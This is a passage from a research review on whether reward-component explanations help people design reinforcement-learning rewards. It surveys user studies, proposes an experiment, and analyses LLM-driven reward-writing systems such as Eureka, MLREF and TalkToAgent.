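A few studies have asked people with technical knowledge to find faults, but not by reading reward components. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), three developers and two designers of a game-playing agent examined games it had lost, using a tree of the future states the agent had considered. In one case, the agent predicted that its base would gain health from one state to the next, which the rules make impossible. This suggested that the agent needed more training with badly damaged bases, which it rarely encountered late in training because it usually won. The participants knew the system well, and the study had no comparison group.

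*ASQ-IT* (2023) describes a tool that lets people search for clips of an agent's behaviour, such as moments when a car changes lane. Thirteen people who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning tried to work out what was wrong with driving agents. One agent's fault involved heading for the top lane, and another's involved trying to hit other cars. Eight participants used the tool, and five watched a fixed HIGHLIGHTS summary. A later paper on the tool, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), reports that searching works better than fixed summaries for debugging. The tool shows what an agent does, but the designer still has to find out which reward component, if any, is responsible.

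Participants in *Interactive Explanations* (2021) repaired an agent's behaviour after questioning its actions, and they felt comfortable with the system. However, they corrected the policy, so the study doesn't show whether they could have corrected a reward.

A single arXiv search for work since January 2025 on user studies, reward designers, debugging and reward decomposition found no experiment in which experts revised a reward with and without component explanations. The search could have missed one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explanation methods, so the shortage of experiments isn't due to a lack of methods. *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, an MIT thesis, discusses how inspecting an agent could help people revise what they asked for, but only as speculation.

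Some recent studies come close to testing whether explanations help people design rewards. In the studies by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners chose and tuned rewards, but with the help of an alignment score rather than an explanation. In the robot studies by Merker and colleagues and in *Asking Smarter Questions*, an explanation could improve the final reward, but a program wrote that reward from people's demonstrations or answers. *Asking Smarter Questions* measured how well the robot recovered the reward and separately asked participants how easy the questions were and whether they understood the questions' purpose.

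Designers also have to judge whether a revision worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid less attention to whether people can tell if their feedback improved a policy, and studies this question using a bank of pretrained policies.

### Does understanding lead to better rewards?

The studies of reward bars don't show that the bars help people design better reward functions. Anderson and colleagues and Septon and colleagues both used agents that were already trained, and no participant rewrote a reward function. Anderson's study excluded anyone with AI training, and Septon's recruited online workers. Experts might gain more from the bars because they know what a Q-value is, or less because they can already infer much of the same information from watching the agent.

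There is a good case for component explanations when a designer starts with a trained agent that misbehaves, because the designer must know the agent's priorities before correcting them. Someone who doesn't know that the lander's agent predicts a crash might spend days adjusting the fuel penalty. The Ms. Pac-Man agent that preferred low-scoring pills to ghosts also shows that the reward function alone can give a false impression of an agent's priorities.

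People can improve a reward without understanding any particular agent. Participants in the study by Ratner and colleagues had no component explanations, but they wrote better rewards when they could handle one environment at a time. Knowing an agent's priorities also doesn't always lead to the right correction. For example, a designer who noticed that the "paranoid" agent expected heavy penalties for harming its friends might wrongly reduce those penalties. The false predictions came from the learning algorithm, and a smaller penalty might make the agent attack its friends when it had a real choice.

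*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) concludes that reward-based explanations may help lay people understand an agent, but that people need further steps before they can act on the explanations. It suggests showing which training experiences affected each component's estimate. With the paranoid agent, this could have helped the designer find the random attacks made during exploration.

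Explanations might also make designers more confident without making them more accurate. Milani and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation with no basis in the agent's decisions can create unfounded trust. They were discussing plain-language explanations that a program learns to generate from human examples, but a chart of faulty component values could have the same effect.

The existing evidence doesn't show that reward bars create false confidence. In the motorway task, Septon and colleagues found that the bars improved accuracy while confidence and satisfaction stayed about the same. In Ms. Pac-Man, people who saw bars were more accurate than people who saw important states on video, but the two groups were about equally satisfied, with average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7. These results show that a designer's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor measure of its value.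 They don't show what happens when the component values are wrong, which is when false confidence would do the most harm.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether component explanations help experts design better reward functions, researchers would need to give experts the same faulty agents and vary only the help they receive. They could test return-based guidance in the same experiment by randomly assigning participants to four groups.

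| | No component explanations | Component explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **No return-based guidance** | Videos, learning curves and total Q-values | The same, plus component Q-values and differences between actions |
| **Return-based guidance** | Videos, learning curves and total Q-values, plus a worksheet for comparing the returns of outcomes | Everything |

All four groups should work with identical agents, trained with the corrected update so that their component values describe a single policy. The groups without explanations would not see those values. Everyone should have the same total time, including time spent learning to use the aids, because that learning takes time away from testing rewards.

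The experiment should cover several domains, such as Hungry Thirsty, Lunar Lander and a driving task. Some agents should have a badly weighted reward, and others a sound reward but a different problem, such as a missing state feature or too little exploration. Agents of the second kind are needed to detect designers who see a large penalty on a chart and reduce it when they should leave the reward alone.

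The main outcome would be the quality of each participant's final reward. For a small task like Hungry Thirsty, researchers can compute the best policy and check whether the reward is valid. They should also train agents on each final reward with algorithms and layouts the participant never used. Before revising anything, the same participants should predict the agent's actions, describe its priorities, identify the fault and rate their confidence. Researchers could then see whether the participants who understood the agent best also wrote the best rewards.

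The study would need many more people than earlier ones. In the Hungry Thirsty study, 47% of rewards were valid in the harder layout. If an aid raised that to 70%, researchers would need about 70 people with the aid and 70 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Because every participant counts towards both comparisons, 140 people in four groups of 35 would be enough to test each aid. Testing whether the aids work better together would take about four times as many people, if the extra benefit were as large as that of one aid alone. Having each person work on several tasks would reduce these numbers somewhat.

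Finding 140 experts would be difficult, as Booth and colleagues recruited 30 from four universities and the two alignment-score studies had 11 each. The computing is more manageable, since testing 140 final rewards for Hungry Thirsty in two layouts, with three algorithms and ten runs each, would take 8,400 training runs. At three to eleven minutes per run, that is 420 to 1,540 hours on one machine, and the runs can be done in parallel.

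## Component feedback when language models write or explain rewards

Researchers have not yet run that experiment with people, but they have run part of it with a language model as the designer. The model writes a reward function as code, a program trains agents on it, and the model revises the code after receiving a log of how each component's value changed during training. According to *MLREF*, Eureka was the first fully automated system of this kind. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) also tested the system without the component values.

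### How Eureka works

Eureka searches for a reward function in five steps:

1. The language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the agent observes.
2. It writes 16 reward functions. Each returns the total reward and a list of named components.
3. A program trains one agent on each reward function and scores it on the task metric.
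4. The program picks the reward function with the best score and turns its training log into text.
5. The model receives that reward function and its log, and writes 16 new versions.

For each task, the researchers ran the five-round search five times, producing up to 400 reward functions. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study tried about four each.

The log gives ten values of each component, taken at regular intervals during training, along with the maximum, mean and minimum. It gives the same figures for the task metric and the length of episodes. Three rules come with it:

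- If the success rate is always near zero, rewrite the whole reward function.
- If a component's value barely changes, the algorithm can't optimise it as written, so rescale, rewrite or discard it.
- If a component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

In one example, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. The reward had one component for speed, exp(speed), and one for posture, exp(torso height).

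| | First value | Fifth value | Tenth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed component | 1.05 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
| Posture component | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Task metric | −0.05 | 3.20 | 3.67 |

The model attributed little effect to the posture component because its value hardly changed. It changed the components to exp(speed/5) and exp(height/10) and added an energy penalty. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Both components became smaller, but posture gained influence relative to speed. At roughly the speed and height in the last column, a small increase in speed had added about 62 times as much reward as an equal increase in height. After the revision, it added about five times as much.

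Eureka's rewards matched or beat the benchmark designers' rewards on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, even though the designers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for their own rewards.

### Removing the component values

Ma and colleagues tested the component feedback by removing everything from the log except the values of the task metric. This lowered the average score by 28.6% on the nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator. The score is 0 for an agent trained directly on the task metric and 1 for an agent trained on the human-written reward. The drop was larger on tasks with many state variables.

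This experiment measures the quality of the final reward, which the studies of reward bars didn't do. Both versions of Eureka received the task metric and used it to pick the best candidate, so the 28.6% difference comes from the other information that the shortened log left out. That information was mostly component values, but it also included episode lengths.

A single task can greatly affect this average. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet scored 11.98, about 12 times the human reward's gain. The researchers capped scores at 3 for their headline average, but they mention no cap for this experiment. Removing the feedback did generally lower performance on individual tasks, which is some reassurance. Still, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found no clear benefit from most design choices in such systems, so the result needs repeating.

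### Why the result may not carry over to people

Eureka logs training averages, which cover only what the agent did, while component Q-values also cover the actions it rejected. The hovering lander from an earlier section rarely crashes once it has learned to hover, so its crash component would be near zero and barely changing in the log. Under Eureka's second rule, that component would be a candidate for rescaling, rewriting or discarding. But the component Q-values would show that the agent hovers because it expects to lose 35 points to crashes if it descends.

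The third rule can mislead too. In the cabinet reward that scored 11.98, the component for opening the drawer is exp(20 × opening). It equals 1 when the drawer is shut and about 2,400 at an opening of 0.39, where the task counts as solved. The other two components never exceed 1. The drawer component needs rescaling under the rule, but the reward worked very well.

Because Eureka tests 16 candidates per round and keeps the best, it can also improve a reward with an edit based on a wrong diagnosis. In a task where two robot hands throw and catch an object, the human-written reward was

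exp(−10*d* − 0.2θ),

where *d* is the object's distance from its target and θ is its rotation error. The log showed that the rotation error stayed at about 2.2 throughout training. The model's stated aim was to make the reward more sensitive to rotation, but the reward it wrote was

exp(−12.5*d* − 0.1θ),

which is half as sensitive to rotation as before. Success still rose from 33% to 64%. The task metric checks only distance, so paying less attention to rotation probably helped.

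In a second example, a robot hand turns an object, and the model added a penalty for spinning it faster than 5 units. The size of the penalty is exp(−10 × (speed − 5)), which is close to 1 just above the threshold but only 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so the penalty almost disappears when the object spins fast. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, though part of that rise may be luck because Eureka trains only one agent per candidate during the search.

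Someone who can do only a few training runs can't rely on selection like this and needs the diagnosis to be right. The experiment shows that component logs help a model produce better candidates, but not that a person would draw the right conclusion from them. Eureka also trained and tested every reward for a given task with the same algorithm and settings, so its rewards could be overfit to that algorithm and those settings.

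### Newer reward-writing systems

Eureka's model receives only the latest chosen reward and its log. *RF-Agent* (2026) keeps earlier attempts in a tree, where each node holds a reward function and its training feedback. Its model uses this history to write the next reward.

In *MLREF*, a language model maintains a pool of named reward components, each with a description and code, and can add, delete, modify or rewrite them one at a time. If every new version of the pool scores well below the best result so far, the system goes back to the previous pool, so that one bad round doesn't destroy components that worked.

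The weights in *MLREF* come partly from the language model's judgement and partly from the correlation between each component's value and the task metric during training. In the humanoid log above, the correlation with the task metric across the ten logged values is 0.87 for speed and −0.16 for posture, calculated without the smoothing and time lags that *MLREF* adds. The high correlation for speed is expected because the task metric itself measures forward speed. The correlation for posture is low because the robot's height hardly varied, but posture still matters because a humanoid that falls over can't run. Correlation can therefore undervalue a component that the agent already satisfies, and the language model's judgement has to correct for this.

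*MLREF* compares the three systems on 17 tasks, using the same language model and about 80 training runs for each.

| | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 7 Isaac Gym tasks | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| Average score on 10 two-handed tasks | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Tasks with the best result, out of 17 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

*MLREF* has the highest averages, but Eureka, the oldest system, has the best result on more tasks than any other system. The first row uses the same kind of human-normalised score as Eureka's experiment, so a few tasks can again dominate the average. *MLREF*'s most striking gain was on the cabinet task, where it succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 70.1% for RF-Agent.

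Its tests of individual mechanisms cover only three tasks. The next table shows performance as a share of the full system's, with and without the block-stacking task. The full system's result on that task was very uncertain (mean 0.313, standard deviation 0.244).

| Change | All three tasks | Without block stacking |
|---|---|---|
| No component pool | 73% | 96% |
| The language model sets the weights alone | 64% | 89% |
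| No written analysis before revising | 53% | 71% |
| Older language model (GPT-4o) | 41% | 45% |

The pool and the correlation-based weights helped mostly on block stacking. Using an older language model hurt results more than removing any one mechanism. The version without written analysis still received the raw training feedback, so it doesn't repeat Eureka's test of component values.

All three systems need a task metric to choose between candidates. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that Eureka's feedback relies on user-defined metrics. It proposes LEARN-Opt, which is designed to work without a predefined evaluation signal. That would suit tasks without a written metric, but the system must then produce its own measure of success, which could be wrong.

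### People and language models working together

A designer can also give Eureka an existing reward to improve. Ma and colleagues tested this on several selected two-handed tasks by using the human-written reward as the output of Eureka's first round. On every one, the final reward did better than both the human reward and the reward Eureka wrote from scratch. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

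In one of these tasks, a robot has to pour from a kettle into a bucket. The human-written reward penalised each hand's distance from its handle. Only when both hands were near their handles did it add a pouring component, 0.5 − 2*d*, where *d* is the distance between the spout and the bucket. In the log, the pouring component stayed close to zero, and there were almost no successes.

The model multiplied the pouring component by 5, weakened the penalties for hand distance and changed 0.5 − 2*d* to 1 − 2*d*. Success rose from 11% to 91%. The last change may have mattered most, but the model made all three at once, so we can't tell from the result which one was responsible. The original component is negative whenever *d* is above 0.25, so moving the second hand into place could reduce the robot's reward. The new one is negative only when *d* is above 0.5. The log showed a problem with pouring,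 but finding this fault required working through the formula.

Here the person contributed code written beforehand. In another experiment, a person watched the humanoid run and described what was wrong. These comments replaced the automatic log, and Eureka wrote one reward per round instead of selecting from 16 rewards.

The first agent moved in squat jumps. After the first comment, it walked like a duck with its torso very low, and after the second, it hopped on one foot. The next revision dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it to be restored. *MLREF* stores its components between rounds, so it is less likely to lose one.

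Twenty students then compared videos of the resulting agent and the best agent from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, although it ran a little slower. The automatic search had aimed only for speed, so the vote shows that people cared about something the task metric left out. The researchers didn't test whether commenting works better than having the same person write the reward.

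*PCGRLLM* (2025), a study of agents that generate game content, compared human-written and model-written rewards in four scenarios. The human-written rewards did better in the two with several conditional goals, and the model-written ones in the two that depended mainly on spatial layout. The study suggests that a model could write a first version for an expert to tune, but this comparison didn't test rewards made that way.

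*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write rewards for a racing game, a vision-language model to compare the results, and feedback from people. The full system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent, but this result doesn't show how much the human feedback contributed.

### Using a language model to explain the components

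TalkToAgent, the system by Kim and colleagues discussed earlier for splitting value by component and time, uses a language model to explain a trained agent. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and the model answers it by working in separate roles, including choosing an explanation method, writing any code needed, checking and debugging that code, and explaining the result.

If the user asks what the agent expects to achieve, TalkToAgent gives a language model the code of the original reward function and a description of the system. The model rewrites the code to return each component separately and names each component. TalkToAgent then plots the components over a simulated run and describes the plot in words.

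Kim and colleagues tested it on a simulation of four connected water tanks. The agent controls two pumps and has to keep the lower two tanks at target levels. Its reward at each step is

*r* = −(100*e*₁² + 100*e*₂² + ‖Δ*u*‖²),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the errors in the two water levels and Δ*u* is the change in the pump settings, all on normalised scales. The model split this into one component for each tank and one for control effort.

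According to the explanation generated for one moment in the simulation, the agent was mainly trying to correct tank 2, because tank 2 had the largest penalty just after the action. That reason isn't sufficient, because both tanks have the same weight and, as with the hopping robot, a large component value doesn't show what determined the action. Comparing the chosen action with another pump setting would show which tank it helped. TalkToAgent can simulate alternative actions, and Kim and colleagues note that users can combine these simulations with the component breakdown.

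Their main accuracy test measured whether the system chose the right type of explanation for 90 example questions, which they repeated ten times.

| Language model | Errors with worked examples | Errors without examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 11.3% | 15.0% |

In a second test, the system had to write code for ten alternative policies, such as a simple on-off controller. It had up to ten attempts at each, and the researchers repeated the test seven times. The debugging role reduced the number of attempts and failures.

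Neither test measures how often the model splits a reward incorrectly. The researchers judged the written explanations from examples, without a user study, and they used only the water-tank task. The published instructions for the checking role cover alternative policies but not rewritten rewards.

Designers can partly check a rewritten reward by running the old and new code on the same recorded steps. The new components should add up to the original reward at every step. This would catch a missing term or a wrong weight, but not swapped labels. If the model swapped the labels for tank 1's and tank 2's penalties, the total would still be correct, but the explanation would describe the wrong tank.
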